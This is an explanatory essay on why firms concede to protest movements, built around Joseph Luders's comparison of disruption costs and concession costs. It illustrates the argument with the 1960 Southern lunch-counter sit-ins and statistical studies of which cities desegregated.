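# Disruption Costs and Concession Costs: When Businesses Give In to Movements

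## Why movements put pressure on businesses

A protest movement is a sustained effort by many people, most of them without official power, to change something by acting together, for example by marching, picketing, boycotting or occupying a building. The movement's target is the firm or authority it demands the change from, and a concession is any part of the demand that the target grants. Some targets grant a great deal and others nothing, and the protest alone often does not explain the difference. In the spring of 1960, Black students across the American South sat down at whites-only lunch counters and asked for service. Stores in Nashville, Tennessee, opened their counters to Black customers on 11 May. Memphis, in the same state, and Atlanta resisted, although protest continued in both cities and Black and white leaders negotiated on and off, as Biggs and Andrews recount in *Protest Campaigns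 and Movement Success* (2015).

The political scientist Joseph Luders used the behavior of Southern businesses during the civil rights movement to explain why some firms give in to a movement while others, facing much the same protest, refuse. He argues that a firm gives in when the losses the movement causes it exceed the losses it expects from granting the demand. Most earlier research on protest had explained the difference in other ways.

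### Going to the company instead of the government

People who object to what a company does can lobby legislators and regulators to stop it, which the LSE (2018), in a blog post on boycotts, calls "public politics". Or they can go to the company itself. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford's business school, set out this second route as a subject of study under the name private politics. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) defines it as conflict, and the settling of conflict, "without reliance on the law or government". It is still politics because people are trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. The subject covers the contest for public sympathy, each consumer's decision whether to join a boycott, the bargaining that ends the boycott, and the arrangement the two sides live under afterwards.

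Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the 2000 Sydney Olympics, cooled its drinks machines with gases that contribute to global warming. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, points out that the environmental group Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. Instead, it produced a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola promised to stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens Olympics. Movements put pressure on businesses partly because it can be faster than lobbying governments. Baron quotes the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2001 that lobbying governments takes forever and that corporations can easily lobby back.

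Putting pressure on businesses does not always work. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage platform in the North Sea. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations dropped by 20 to 30 percent, and the company abandoned the plan. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a national boycott unless it placed 15 percent of its deposits, wholesale business and purchasing with Black-owned firms, to match the Black share of its sales. The brewer fought back with a publicity campaign, and a year later Jackson withdrew the criticism. Customers can switch beers about as easily as they can switch petrol brands, so ease of switching cannot fully explain the different outcomes. Baron attributes the brewer's success largely to its record of minority employment and its good standing with Black leaders in its home city, St. Louis.

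Baron also warns against judging boycotts by the famous cases. The boycotts people remember are mostly ones that worked, and he suspects that a full count would show most of them failing. But some firms change their conduct early to avoid becoming targets, much as Congress drafts bills with the president's veto in mind, and a count of boycotts would not include those changes.

Civil rights activists in the South also targeted businesses because change through legislatures and courts was slow or out of reach. By 1964 nearly every state outside the South had a law against discrimination in public accommodations, such as restaurants, hotels and theatres, but no Southern state had come close to passing one, according to Wright (2015), in *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. Activists had used lawsuits against segregated schools. But Pollitt (1960), in *Dime Store Demonstrations*,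 a law professor's account of the first sixty days of the sit-ins, observes that lawsuits took money and endless patience, whereas the lunch-counter struggle "required only courage" and a readiness to turn the other cheek. Many students told reporters that they had joined because progress on schools was slow. By Biggs and Andrews's count, businesses were a target in roughly half of the civil rights protests in the South in 1960 and 1961.

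Baron's definition of private politics only partly fits these campaigns. The protesters used private politics, but police arrested them, mayors set up committees to negotiate, and much of the result was public, including a federal statute. *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (Andrews and Gaby 2015) describes the movement's influence on Washington as indirect: most of the protest targeted local businesses, while at the national level the movement influenced politicians.

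### Segregation by law and by custom

Jim Crow, the system that kept Black and white Southerners apart, took shape in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It covered buses, parks, workplaces, hospitals, prisons, saloons and churches. It appeared earliest and was most elaborate in growing industrial cities such as Birmingham and Atlanta, where Black and white people could hardly avoid meeting. John Lewis, later a leader of the Nashville sit-ins, remembered his family planning car journeys around the service stations where they could safely stop. *Civil Rights in America* (Salvatore, Garcia and colleagues, 2004), a study for the National Park Service, describes how the rules came from a mixture of state laws, local ordinances and custom, and varied from place to place.

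A firm that the law requires to segregate is in no position to concede. By 1960, the law required fairly little segregation in shops and restaurants. After *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools, federal courts consistently ruled that states could not enforce racial discrimination, and Wright notes that most laws requiring segregation were gone by the 1960s. Pollitt could still cite a Virginia statute and an ordinance in Durham, North Carolina, but he thought that in most places custom, tradition and "fear of losing white business" kept the counters segregated. Some restaurant owners said that serving Black customers would require them to install two more toilets, but Pollitt found that North Carolina required separate toilets in factories, not in restaurants. On city buses in Montgomery, Alabama, however, separate seating was a legal requirement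 and not simply the bus company's choice.

The law supported owners who chose to turn people away. Florida's governor cited a 1957 state law that allowed restaurants to refuse anyone they considered undesirable, and in early 1960 Virginia's legislature passed three trespass laws against the sit-ins, with penalties of up to $1,000 and twelve months in jail. But laws of this kind still let owners serve people if they wanted to, so it made sense for protesters to put pressure on the owners.

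Merchants who refused to desegregate mostly gave a commercial reason. When the minister James Lawson and others asked two Nashville department store owners in late 1959 to start serving Black customers, the owners replied that they would lose more business than they gained. Grabmeier (2022), in *How white consumers helped drive discrimination by businesses*, reports on research that found white customers' preferences helped push businesses to discriminate before 1964. But Wright, in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, finds that when stores desegregated, white customers reacted far more mildly than the owners had feared, and the change was good for trade. He asks how profit-seeking firms came to resist a change that would be profitable. Both findings can be true, because owners had to rely on forecasts, which can exaggerate a real danger.

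Dime stores (cheap variety chains such as Woolworth and Kress) and department stores were the obvious place to start. They sold goods to Black shoppers. A Black woman could buy shoes, a hat or lingerie in a store that would not seat her and serve her a cup of coffee. Practice also varied. Some places sold Black customers food to take away, some let them eat standing up, and some let them sit at the counter but not in a booth. In Winston-Salem and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a few managers responded to the sit-ins by removing the stools and letting everybody eat standing up.

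White Southerners noticed the inconsistency too. Florida's governor, LeRoy Collins, called the sit-ins "illegal and dangerous" on 3 March 1960, but on 20 March he said in a statewide broadcast that it was "unfair and morally wrong" for a store to invite the public in and then bar Black customers from one department. Of the letters he received within a week, 2,381 supported him and 288 did not. People who write to a governor are not a random sample, but the inconsistency was evidently easy to understand.

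Dime stores also stood to lose money from Black customers, unlike restaurants that had never served them. Boycotts soon accompanied the sit-ins, and participants in Petersburg, Virginia, called theirs "a secession of Negro patronage".

### From Montgomery to the Civil Rights Act

The main events, with dates chiefly from Biggs and Andrews and Wright, ran as follows.

- **1955–56:** Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycott the city's buses.
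- **1 February 1960:** Four Black college students sit down at the Woolworth lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. By mid-April there are sit-in campaigns in more than 60 cities, in every Southern state except Mississippi.
- **May to July 1960:** Lunch counters desegregate in Nashville (11 May), Winston-Salem (25 May) and Greensboro (25 July).
- **1961:** The Freedom Riders travel through the South by bus to challenge segregation on interstate routes.
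- **1962:** Campaign against segregation in Albany, Georgia.
- **1963:** Campaign in Birmingham, Alabama. By the summer, merchant groups in most of the large Southern cities have settled with protesters. In November a Justice Department memo reports almost no further progress since the middle of October.
- **2 July 1964:** President Lyndon Johnson signs the Civil Rights Act. Its Title II outlaws racial discrimination in hotels, restaurants, theatres and other public accommodations engaged in interstate commerce.

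Historians differ on how much credit to give the protests and the federal law. Kevin Young, in *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, argues that the movement won because it directly hurt the interests of white business owners. The research that Grabmeier reports suggests that discrimination would not have ended without the federal law. Wright credits both. In his account, business owners gave in reluctantly, after heavy losses from years of protest, but the local settlements were incomplete. A city might have integrated lunch counters and segregated restaurants, and Title II was needed to desegregate the rest. The settlements reached before July 1964 are the useful evidence on why firms concede, because no federal law yet required those firms to serve Black customers.

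### From the movement's strength to the target's interests

For a long time, sociologists paid much less attention to what movements achieve than to how they begin and grow. Giugni (1998) reviewed the field in *Was It Worth the Effort?* and found little systematic research on outcomes. The researchers who did study outcomes looked mainly at the movement and its surroundings. From the 1970s they argued over whether movements win by disruption or by building formal organisations. Snow and Cress (2000) compared 15 campaigns in eight American cities and explained the results by organisation, tactics, political context and framing (how activists present their issue).

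Luders's article "The Economics of Movement Success" (2006) examined how businesses responded to civil rights protest, and his book *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change* (2010) extended the argument to political authorities. In its opening chapter, *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (2010), he asks why targets give in to demands and criticizes earlier research for often producing "contradictory or inconclusive findings". He instead considers what the protest and the demand would each cost the particular target. The case studies in a later chapter, *Local Struggles* (2010), follow targets as they add up those costs and guess what third parties will do.

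Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, credit Luders with being the first to set out in detail how to analyse the target's role, though they name earlier scholars who had noted how little theory there was about targets. The benefit of this analysis is clearest in cases like Nashville and Memphis. If one movement uses the same tactics in two places and gets different responses, its strength and tactics cannot explain the difference, but how vulnerable the targets were might.

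A more basic objection is that protest seldom matters at all. Biggs and Andrews collect several versions of it. Burstein and Sausner argued in 2005 that collective action "has no impact on policy because there is so little of it", and that parties and public opinion shape policy instead. By 2007, after studying ecology, anti-nuclear and peace protests, Giugni had come to the similar view that movements are minorities with little power, so change probably comes from elsewhere. Amenta went further in 2014 and wrote that mass disruption often backfires. Statistics give them some support, since most studies that compare the number of protests in a country or state with what its government did the following year find no direct effect.

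Nearly all of that evidence concerns governments, however, and national totals can hide a small group's effect on a single business. A few dozen students can fill every seat at a lunch counter at noon, even though they are a negligible share of a state's voters. Research on companies does show that protest can be costly. King and Soule found in 2007 that demonstrations against a firm depressed its share returns over a period of weeks. Biggs and Andrews point out that such findings do not establish whether the cost is enough to make a firm concede. The firm's decision also depends on what it expects to lose by conceding.

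## The two costs and the four predicted responses

Luders explains a firm's response to a movement by comparing two costs. The disruption cost is what the firm loses, directly or indirectly, because of the movement. For a store, it includes sales lost when boycotters shop elsewhere, protesters occupy the lunch counter, and other shoppers stay away to avoid a scene. It also includes whatever the owner spends on guards, lawyers or advertising because of the protest. Turner and De Fazio treat this cost as the measure of a movement's leverage over a particular target.

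A loss counts as a disruption cost only if the firm could expect to stop it by conceding. Conceding won't recover last month's lost sales or bring back customers who have since found a shop they like better. A store that has lost a great deal to a boycott may still have little reason to give in if the boycott is about to collapse anyway.

Luders defines the concession cost as the "actual or anticipated losses resulting from acceding to movement demands". It includes the expense of making the change, the customers who leave because of it, and any punishment from counter-mobilization (organized action by the movement's opponents). It can also include the cost of later demands. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and Diermeier (2007) modelled how activists choose their targets and found that a firm that reveals itself to be soft attracts more aggressive demands and threats.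 A firm may therefore refuse a demand that would be inexpensive to meet in order to look tough.

In the simplest version of their model, activists make a demand, promise the firm a reward for accepting and threaten harm if it refuses. The firm accepts if its profit after conceding, plus the reward, is at least its present profit minus the harm. Luders makes the same comparison without the reward. A reward such as new customers or public praise offsets part of the concession cost.

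Both costs are the target's own estimates before it decides. The Nashville department store owners who expected to lose more business than they gained by conceding had a high concession cost, even if their white customers would in fact have stayed. The estimates rest partly on guesses about third parties, as they do in Luders's case studies, so an owner who guesses wrong can refuse a profitable change without contradicting the argument. This makes the argument harder to test, because sales ledgers don't record what the owner expected, and inferring it from the owner's decision would be circular.

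The costs also differ from one demand to another. In *Patterns of Regional Change* (2010), another chapter of his book, Luders objects to treating a movement as a single thing, because it brings many demands and tactics, each with its own mix of costs. In Atlanta, registration drives added Black voters to the rolls, while school desegregation went no further than token changes. A single target can also grant one demand and refuse another. Turner and De Fazio show that in November 1968 Northern Ireland's government promised fairer allocation of housing but not a vote for every adult in local elections.

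### Lost trade and bad press

In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group, boycotted Disney for employing too few Latino executives. Disney's sales stayed strong, but newspapers kept covering the boycott, and the share price fell 3.48 percent below its expected level. Disney then announced it would promote eight Latinos to top executive positions, and the coalition called off the boycott.

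Brayden King of Northwestern University's business school uses this case to distinguish two kinds of harm. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) defines market disruption as damage to a firm's ability to gain or use market resources. Lost sales and blocked work are both examples. Mediated disruption reaches the firm through third parties, usually the press, which publicizes the movement's accusations and damages the firm's image. Firms sometimes spend heavily to repair that damage. In 1990, Burger King bought advertisements in national newspapers to defend its values, two months into a boycott by a Christian group that objected to the television shows the company sponsored.

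King measured both kinds of disruption for 133 American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, with 189 corporate targets. For market disruption, he compared each firm's share price, on the day the boycott was announced and the day after, with the price expected from general market movements. For mediated disruption, he counted the newspaper articles that followed the announcement, for six months or until the firm conceded.

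On average, the announcement of a boycott pushed the share price 0.46 percent below its expected level. Organizers had little influence on this initial fall, since neither the size of the sponsoring group nor demonstrations nor celebrity support predicted it. Large firms lost more, while firms with plenty of free cash or a high place in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies lost less. Organizers had more influence over press coverage. Boycotts by large organizations drew more than ten times as many further articles as boycotts by informal groups, and a celebrity's endorsement nearly quadrupled the number. This coverage also hurt the share price. When a new article appeared, the share price did worse by about two thirds of a percentage point for every earlier article on the boycott. Anyone estimating a firm's disruption cost therefore has to avoid counting the same loss as both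 bad press and lost value.

Researchers disagree about which kind of disruption makes firms concede. King found that firms were more likely to concede when more articles appeared, and that a fall in the share price no longer had a statistically significant effect once he controlled for the articles. But his estimate of that effect was 0.10 both with and without the control, and it was barely significant without it, so this is weak evidence that the share price mattered less than the publicity. *The Leverage of Protest* (Banerjee and Case, 2019) studied protests against large American corporations between 2005 and 2009 and came to the opposite conclusion, that market disruption won concessions while bad press and damaged reputations did not.

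Neither study refutes the other, because they cover different tactics and mostly different years, and King's includes only boycotts reported in a national newspaper. Luders's argument is consistent with either result. Harm through the press is a disruption cost as long as managers expect it to stop when they concede. They may reasonably doubt this, since a bad reputation can outlast the dispute that caused it.

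### Four kinds of target

Luders sorts targets by whether each cost is high or low, which gives four combinations and a predicted response for each.

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |

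An accommodator can end a damaging protest by making a concession that hurts it little. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Withdrawing one advertisement costs a car company very little, and as King recounts, Toyota soon withdrew it and announced a 35 percent increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses. A resister is barely hurt by the protest but would be hurt a lot by meeting the demand, so it can wait for the protesters to go home.

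A conformer has little to lose whether it concedes or refuses, so it does what its neighbors do. Its behavior should change when local custom changes, even if nobody protests against it in particular. A vacillator will lose heavily either way. It may offer a small concession in the hope of satisfying some of the protesters, talk to gain time, or try to have the protest broken up, and then change course when that fails.

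Whether a cost is high or low depends on the target. A loss that would close a corner shop may barely affect a national chain, so the same sit-in can make the shop an accommodator while the chain remains a resister. Luders calls this the target's vulnerability.

The table's predictions differ from the simple rule that a firm concedes when disruption would cost it more than conceding. Suppose a protest will cost a store $100,000. If granting the demand would cost $10,000, the store is an accommodator, and it should concede under both the rule and the table. If granting the demand would cost $90,000, the store should still concede under the rule, because it saves $10,000, but it is now a vacillator, and Luders predicts that it will waver. The predictions also differ when both costs are low. Under the rule, a firm would break with its neighbors to save $50, while under the table it would follow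 custom.

Wavering can be reasonable when both costs are high. The owner can only estimate them, and a small error in either estimate would reverse the decision. Another week of news about the boycott might also reverse it. The simple rule also gives the store only two options, and a store that stands to lose at least $90,000 either way has good reason to look for a third, such as a compromise that costs $20,000 and satisfies enough of the protesters. The rule works best for accommodators and resisters, whose two costs are too far apart for small errors to matter.

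If a vacillator may concede a little, negotiate or crack down, almost anything it does fits the prediction, so such cases support the argument only weakly.

Data on governments allow a rough check of these predictions. *Accommodating the Hong Kong Protests, It's Not Too Surprising* (Klein 2019) reports on 10,133 protest events in 161 countries between 1990 and 2014. Klein treats disruption costs as higher when a protest is larger, lasts longer or happens in the capital, and concession costs as higher when protesters want officials removed, repeat their demands or use violence. When both costs were low, the estimated chance that the government would ignore the protest was 75 percent. This is close to Luders's prediction for conformers, if carrying on as usual counts as following custom. When both were high, the estimated chance of repression was 34 percent and the chance of accommodation only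 6 percent.

Governments were also more likely to combine several responses to the same protest as both costs rose, much as predicted for vacillators. But they used repression, by which Klein means beating, shooting or killing protesters, far more often than they made concessions. Store owners cannot order such violence, so businesses facing two high costs may behave differently.

### The comparison over time

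A boycott usually ends at some point, while a concession may last for good. To compare them, a firm has to add up each loss over the time it expects the loss to last. Let D be the firm's weekly loss from the protest, T the number of weeks the protest would continue if the firm refused, and p the probability that conceding would end it. Let C be the weekly loss from conceding, and L the number of weeks that loss would last. The firm does better by conceding if

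p × D × T > C × L

The left side is the disruption loss the firm can expect to avoid by conceding, and the right side is the loss it takes on by doing so. If p is zero because the protesters would continue anyway, the firm gains nothing by conceding, however much the protest hurts it.

Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, treat a concession as irreversible and assume it costs the firm a constant amount, c, in every period afterward. Future losses matter less than immediate ones, so they discount them at a rate r, which makes the total cost c/r. Losing $4,000 a week forever, discounted at 0.1 percent a week (about 5 percent a year), is equivalent to losing $4 million now. By comparison, a year-long boycott at $3,000 a week costs at most $156,000. A movement has a much better chance if the cost of its demand fades, for example because angry customers eventually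 come back.

The length of the protest is also not fixed in advance. A boycott also burdens the boycotters, who go without a product or buy a worse substitute, and each side hopes the other will give up first. Egorov and Harstad model this as a war of attrition, in which either side may give up at any moment. Shell gave in to Greenpeace after two months. Citigroup took about four years, from 2000 to 2004, to give in to the Rainforest Action Network, which objected to its loans to mining and logging companies. Nestlé faced years of boycotts over its marketing of baby formula without making any credible change of its own, and in some countries governments stepped in instead. A firm that concedes after years of refusing may have faced much the same weekly costs throughout and held out because it hoped the boycotters would give up.

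The probability p depends partly on trust. If activists cannot convince a firm that they will stop after winning, the firm has to expect a bigger demand next, and in Baron and Diermeier's model it fights. If the activists can commit to stopping, a responsive target concedes at once.

### One store, several forecasts

A hypothetical store makes a profit of $10,000 a week. A boycott by Black customers costs it $3,000 of that profit. The owner expects that if the store desegregates, white customers who account for $4,000 of the weekly profit will leave. In this example, the two losses add together and no new customers arrive.

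If the owner refuses, the store makes $7,000 a week for as long as the boycott lasts. If the owner concedes and the boycott ends, it makes $6,000 a week until the white customers return. If the owner concedes and the boycott continues, it makes $3,000 a week. If the owner expects the white customers never to return, a boycott of this size can't justify conceding, however long it lasts, because conceding would replace a weekly loss of $3,000 with one of $4,000.

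Suppose the owner expects the white customers to return after ten weeks. Conceding then costs $40,000 in total, and the owner should concede if the expected saving from ending the boycott exceeds that. The saving depends on how long the boycott would otherwise last and on the chance that conceding ends it.

| The boycott would last another | Conceding is certain to end it | Even chance | One chance in four |
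|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | $24,000: refuse | $12,000: refuse | $6,000: refuse |
| 20 weeks | $60,000: concede | $30,000: refuse | $15,000: refuse |
| 52 weeks | $156,000: concede | $78,000: concede | $39,000: refuse |

If the owner is sure that conceding will end the boycott, the store breaks even by conceding when the boycott would otherwise last a little over 13 weeks. If the owner sees only an even chance that conceding will end it, the break-even length doubles to almost 27 weeks. Protesters can therefore gain as much by credibly promising to stop as by doubling how long they can keep up the boycott.

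The owner's forecast of the white reaction matters just as much. Suppose white customers would take away only $1,000 a week for ten weeks if the owner conceded, but the owner expects to lose $4,000 a week. The owner will sit out an eight-week boycott, losing $24,000 to avoid a loss of $10,000. Luders's argument predicts this mistaken refusal from what the owner believed. The forecast also depends on whether white customers have another segregated store to go to, which gives competing stores a reason to concede together.

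### What would count against the argument

A fair test needs evidence of the costs that is independent of the decision, such as sales figures, minutes of meetings or what owners told each other beforehand. The clearest evidence against Luders would be firms that refused to concede even though their own records showed they expected conceding to be cheaper and to end the protest. Firms that granted expensive demands to movements that were hardly hurting them would also count against him, unless they did so to avert a worse threat. It would take many such stubborn or generous owners to refute a general claim about businesses.

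The argument also implies that if firms face the same demand and expect the same concession cost, those losing more to the protest should concede more often. Among firms losing equal amounts, concessions should be more common where firms expect them to cost less. If either difference failed to appear across many firms, the cost in question would not have the effect Luders attributes to it. He chose his case studies so that the targets' costs varied, but he grants that case studies are less useful for showing how robust the relationship is.

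Klein estimated that the chance of a government accommodating a movement rose from 3 percent at the lowest disruption costs to 17 percent at the highest, and fell from 11 percent at the lowest concession costs to 2.5 percent at the highest. Accommodation remained unlikely even at the highest disruption costs.

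## The lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960

Klein's figures show how governments respond to protest. The sit-ins allow a similar comparison for businesses, because Black students across the South made the same demand of much the same stores within ten weeks. Some accounts also record what the stores lost.

### How a sit-in cost a store money

Fast-food chains were only getting started in 1960, and most people still shopped downtown. Most large stores there had a lunch counter, where a coffee cost a dime and a cheeseburger, fries and a Coke cost 60 cents, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive. Dissent's *The Young*, an account from the time, describes how well-dressed students quietly entered a store, always a local branch of a national chain, and sat down at the counter. The staff refused to serve them, so the store sold nothing at the seats they occupied.

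A store could end a sit-in by closing its lunch counter. Some managers stacked goods on the counter, roped it off or turned out the lights, and the Kress store in Orangeburg, South Carolina, removed the seats, according to Stories of Struggle's *Sit-Ins And Boycotts*. But the store lost lunch sales whether it closed the counter or let the sit-in continue.

The sit-ins hurt sales in the stores' other departments as well as at the lunch counters. White hecklers who came to defend segregation added to the losses, because some shoppers stayed away to avoid the trouble. Biggs and Andrews point out that these shoppers included white people who favored segregation.

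Black customers, meanwhile, boycotted entire stores that had segregated counters. In Pine Bluff, Arkansas, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) counted Black customers at three variety stores for nine hours. It found 34 in Woolworth's and 72 in Newberry's, both under boycott, and 2,085 in Kress, which had no lunch counter and so was not boycotted. The Southern Regional Council, an interracial group that worked for better race relations, reported these counts in *Student Protest Movement* (1960). The NAACP was not neutral, and Kress may already have been the most popular of the three stores, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap. The council also noted disagreement in other cities about how well the boycotts were working.

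The chains also had branches in the North, where the lunch counters already served everyone. Protesters picketed them anyway, because shoppers in New York could punish Woolworth's for segregating its counters in North Carolina. In February, The New York Times (1960) reported a thirty-member picket line outside a Woolworth's on West 125th Street, organized by the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group. In March, more than 1,000 union workers joined lunch-hour pickets at three of the largest Woolworth stores in midtown Manhattan, according to the Chicago Defender (1960). Time mentions other pickets in Madison and Boston. Sales lost in Manhattan would show up in the company's accounts, though not in a Southern manager's. This may be why CORE advised the students to concentrate on Woolworth's alone, as Time reported that year.

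### Greensboro

On 1 February four freshmen from North Carolina A&T, a Black college in Greensboro, bought a few small items at Woolworth's, kept the receipts, and sat down at the lunch counter. When the staff refused to serve them, they showed the receipts and asked why the store accepted their money everywhere else. The manager, Clarence Harris, told the clerk to ignore them and hoped they would get bored and leave, according to Alston's *Greensboro Sit-Ins at Woolworth's, February-July 1960*. The police would arrest them only if Harris pressed charges, and he decided not to as long as they stayed peaceful.

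By Wednesday students occupied 63 of the 65 lunch-counter seats, and by Friday more than 300 were protesting. White men and teenagers came downtown to heckle them, and one set fire to a Black man's coat. On Saturday a bomb threat closed the store, and the students agreed to pause the protest while city leaders looked for a settlement.

The mayor's committee proposed that the variety stores integrate about two-thirds of their lunch seating and reserve the rest for whites. The merchants refused, saying their counters should follow the same rules as restaurants. The *Greensboro Daily News* answered that restaurants sold only food, while these stores were vulnerable because they were "serving to all at nine counters but denying service at the tenth".

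The sit-ins resumed on 1 April, and as many as 1,200 students picketed downtown businesses. Kress roped off its counter, and police arrested about 45 students who went past the rope. Many of the college students left for the summer in May, but high school students and other residents kept up the pickets and the boycott, according to NCpedia, the state library's online encyclopedia. The merchants could therefore no longer count on the summer break to end the protest.

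Sales at the Greensboro Woolworth's fell by $200,000, or 20 percent, in 1960, and the store's profits fell by half, according to Object of History's *Segregation is Wrong*. Profits fall faster than sales because a store still has to pay its rent and most of its wages when customers stay away. Smithsonian Magazine instead puts the reported loss at $150,000, and NCpedia says that sales fell by 50 percent, though that figure may be the fall in profits.

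Harris estimated that Black customers made up only 5 percent of his trade. If he was right, a boycott by all of them could explain at most a quarter of the drop in sales. The rest must have come from lost lunch-counter sales and from other shoppers staying away. *Sit-in Movement of the 1960s*, an encyclopedia entry, says that many white shoppers avoided the store to keep clear of trouble. Harris had some reason to give a low figure, since he argued that the people who really wanted the store integrated had never shopped there. But even if the true share was twice his estimate, the boycott would account for no more than half of the drop.

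By April, Alston writes, Woolworth's regional office had told Harris to integrate and left the date to him. NCpedia adds that the office wanted other stores to join in, and that by June Harris feared for his job. Nearby Winston-Salem had integrated its counters on 25 May. Time reported that Greensboro police detectives went to watch and saw white and Black customers sitting side by side without disorder, insults or even stares. On 25 July the Greensboro counter opened to seated customers of all races, a date the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2016) also gives. The first Black people to eat there were store employees invited by the managers, and there was no disturbance.

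This sequence fits Luders's argument, but it doesn't show whether disruption costs or concession costs changed Harris's mind. The losses were growing, and the news from Winston-Salem gave him less reason to fear desegregating.

### Nashville and Little Rock

Nashville's stores gave in more than two months before Greensboro's. Tennessee State University's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1959-1961)* reports that students began sitting in there on 13 February and that 81 of them, convicted of disorderly conduct at the end of the month, went to jail rather than pay their fines. A committee set up by Mayor Ben West suggested integrating only part of the seating for a 90-day trial. The students refused because the plan "involves the same stigma". The State of Tennessee's *Commemorating Nashville's African American Community of the 1960s* notes that Black shoppers also stayed away through the Easter season,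 which hurt downtown businesses.

On 19 April a bomb destroyed the home of Z. Alexander Looby, the students' lawyer. More than 2,000 people marched to City Hall that day, where West, answering a student's question, said the counters should be desegregated. Merchants and protest leaders then negotiated in secret, and six stores opened their counters in May. Black customers arrived in twos and threes, and the staff served them without incident. BlackPast's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1960)* (2016) gives the date of the opening as 10 May, a day earlier than Biggs and Andrews do.

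Merchants in Little Rock, Arkansas, held out. About 50 students from Philander Smith College sat in at Woolworth's on 10 March, and pickets and an attempted boycott followed. But the Southern Regional Council reported strong opposition to boycotting among the city's Black residents. In its review *The Student Protest Movement* (1961), the Council found that protesters had achieved most where all parts of the Black community were united. A boycott that many people ignore costs a store less, so Luders would expect Little Rock's merchants to be slower to give in. Biggs and Andrews instead attribute the outcome to the city's distance from other centers of the movement, although it had strong organizations and plenty of protest. Two cities are too few to tell which explanation is better.

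In some states, a great deal of protest won no desegregation. The council counted at least 947 arrests in South Carolina by September 1961, about a quarter of its total for the South and the border states, but found no desegregation there or in Alabama, Louisiana or Mississippi. Officials in these states could act against the protesters themselves. When 35 students from Alabama State College sat in at a courthouse lunch counter in Montgomery, Governor John Patterson threatened to withdraw the college's state funding unless it expelled them. The college expelled nine and put the rest on probation, as the United States National Student Association (1960) reported in *A Survey of the Southern Student Sit-In Movement and Nationwide Student Activity*.

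A crackdown like this makes protest harder and probably also makes merchants more afraid to concede. Anyone who simply compares cities with and without sit-ins may therefore credit the sit-ins with concessions that were due to a milder political climate.

### Comparing 334 cities

Biggs and Andrews tried to separate the two. They studied all 334 cities in 14 Southern and border states that had at least 10,000 people and 1,000 non-white residents. Sit-ins took place in 66 of these cities between 1 February and 14 April 1960. To measure desegregation, they used CORE's lists of places where a drug, variety or department store had desegregated its lunch counter. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 cities were listed. A single counter could put a city on the list, so the study measures whether desegregation started, not how far it went.

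Biggs and Andrews stopped counting sit-ins in mid-April so that the protests they measured would come before desegregation. By their dating, Nashville was the first city to desegregate. The Southern Regional Council, however, recorded that most downtown counters in Galveston, Texas, had desegregated on 5 April, before the count ended. This probably matters little, because the effect of sit-ins remained statistically significant when Biggs and Andrews left out each city in turn.

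Their counts give this simple comparison:

| | Desegregated by end of 1961 | Still segregated | Share desegregated | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with early sit-ins | 41 | 25 | 62% | 1.64 |
| Cities without | 49 | 219 | 18% | 0.22 |

The odds in the last column are the number of cities that desegregated divided by the number that did not. They were about seven times as high in cities with sit-ins as in cities without them, without adjusting for other differences between the two groups.

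Biggs and Andrews first worked out where sit-ins were likely to happen. Sit-ins were more likely where there were many Black college students, a college chapter of the NAACP, or a chapter of CORE. They were less likely where more voters backed strict segregationists, and much less likely in the most oppressive states. Because some of these conditions could also promote desegregation, Biggs and Andrews included them in the main analysis, along with other measures of the movement's organization, white opposition, and the local economy, including Black residents' incomes and jobs.

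The main analysis uses logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each condition changes the odds when the others stay the same. In words, the formula is

log odds of desegregation = baseline + effects of the city's other conditions + s × (sit-in in the city) + n × (sit-ins elsewhere)

The sit-in term is 1 if the city had an early sit-in and 0 if not. Each sit-in elsewhere is weighted by one over the square root of its distance, so closer ones count for more. Because the formula uses logarithms, adding s multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Biggs and Andrews estimated that number at 4.97 for desegregation by the end of 1960 and 4.79 by the end of 1961. A sit-in therefore raised the odds about fivefold, and part of the sevenfold gap in the table came from other differences between the cities.

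Multiplying the odds of desegregation by five raises its probability by a smaller factor. A city with a 10 percent chance of desegregating without a sit-in has odds of 1 to 9. A sit-in raises those odds to 5 to 9, which is a 36 percent chance. In a city that starts with an even chance, a sit-in raises the probability from 50 percent to 83 percent.

### How well the result holds up

The fivefold figure is a rough estimate. Its standard error implies that the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 16. Even a multiple of 1.5 would be an increase, and the estimate changed little under most of the paper's checks.

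They repeated the analysis with the Southern Regional Council's list of desegregated cities instead of CORE's, and the estimated multiple rose to 6.94. They then compared cities only with others in the same state, which removes the effect of statewide factors such as a hostile governor. The multiple was 4.3 with CORE's lists and 7.7 with the council's.

They also dropped each of the other conditions in turn. The weakest result came from leaving out the share of Black workers in skilled and semi-skilled manual jobs, which cut the multiple to 2.8 and left it just short of statistical significance. Cities with more of these workers were less likely to desegregate, and the authors could find no explanation for this. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on an unexplained pattern.

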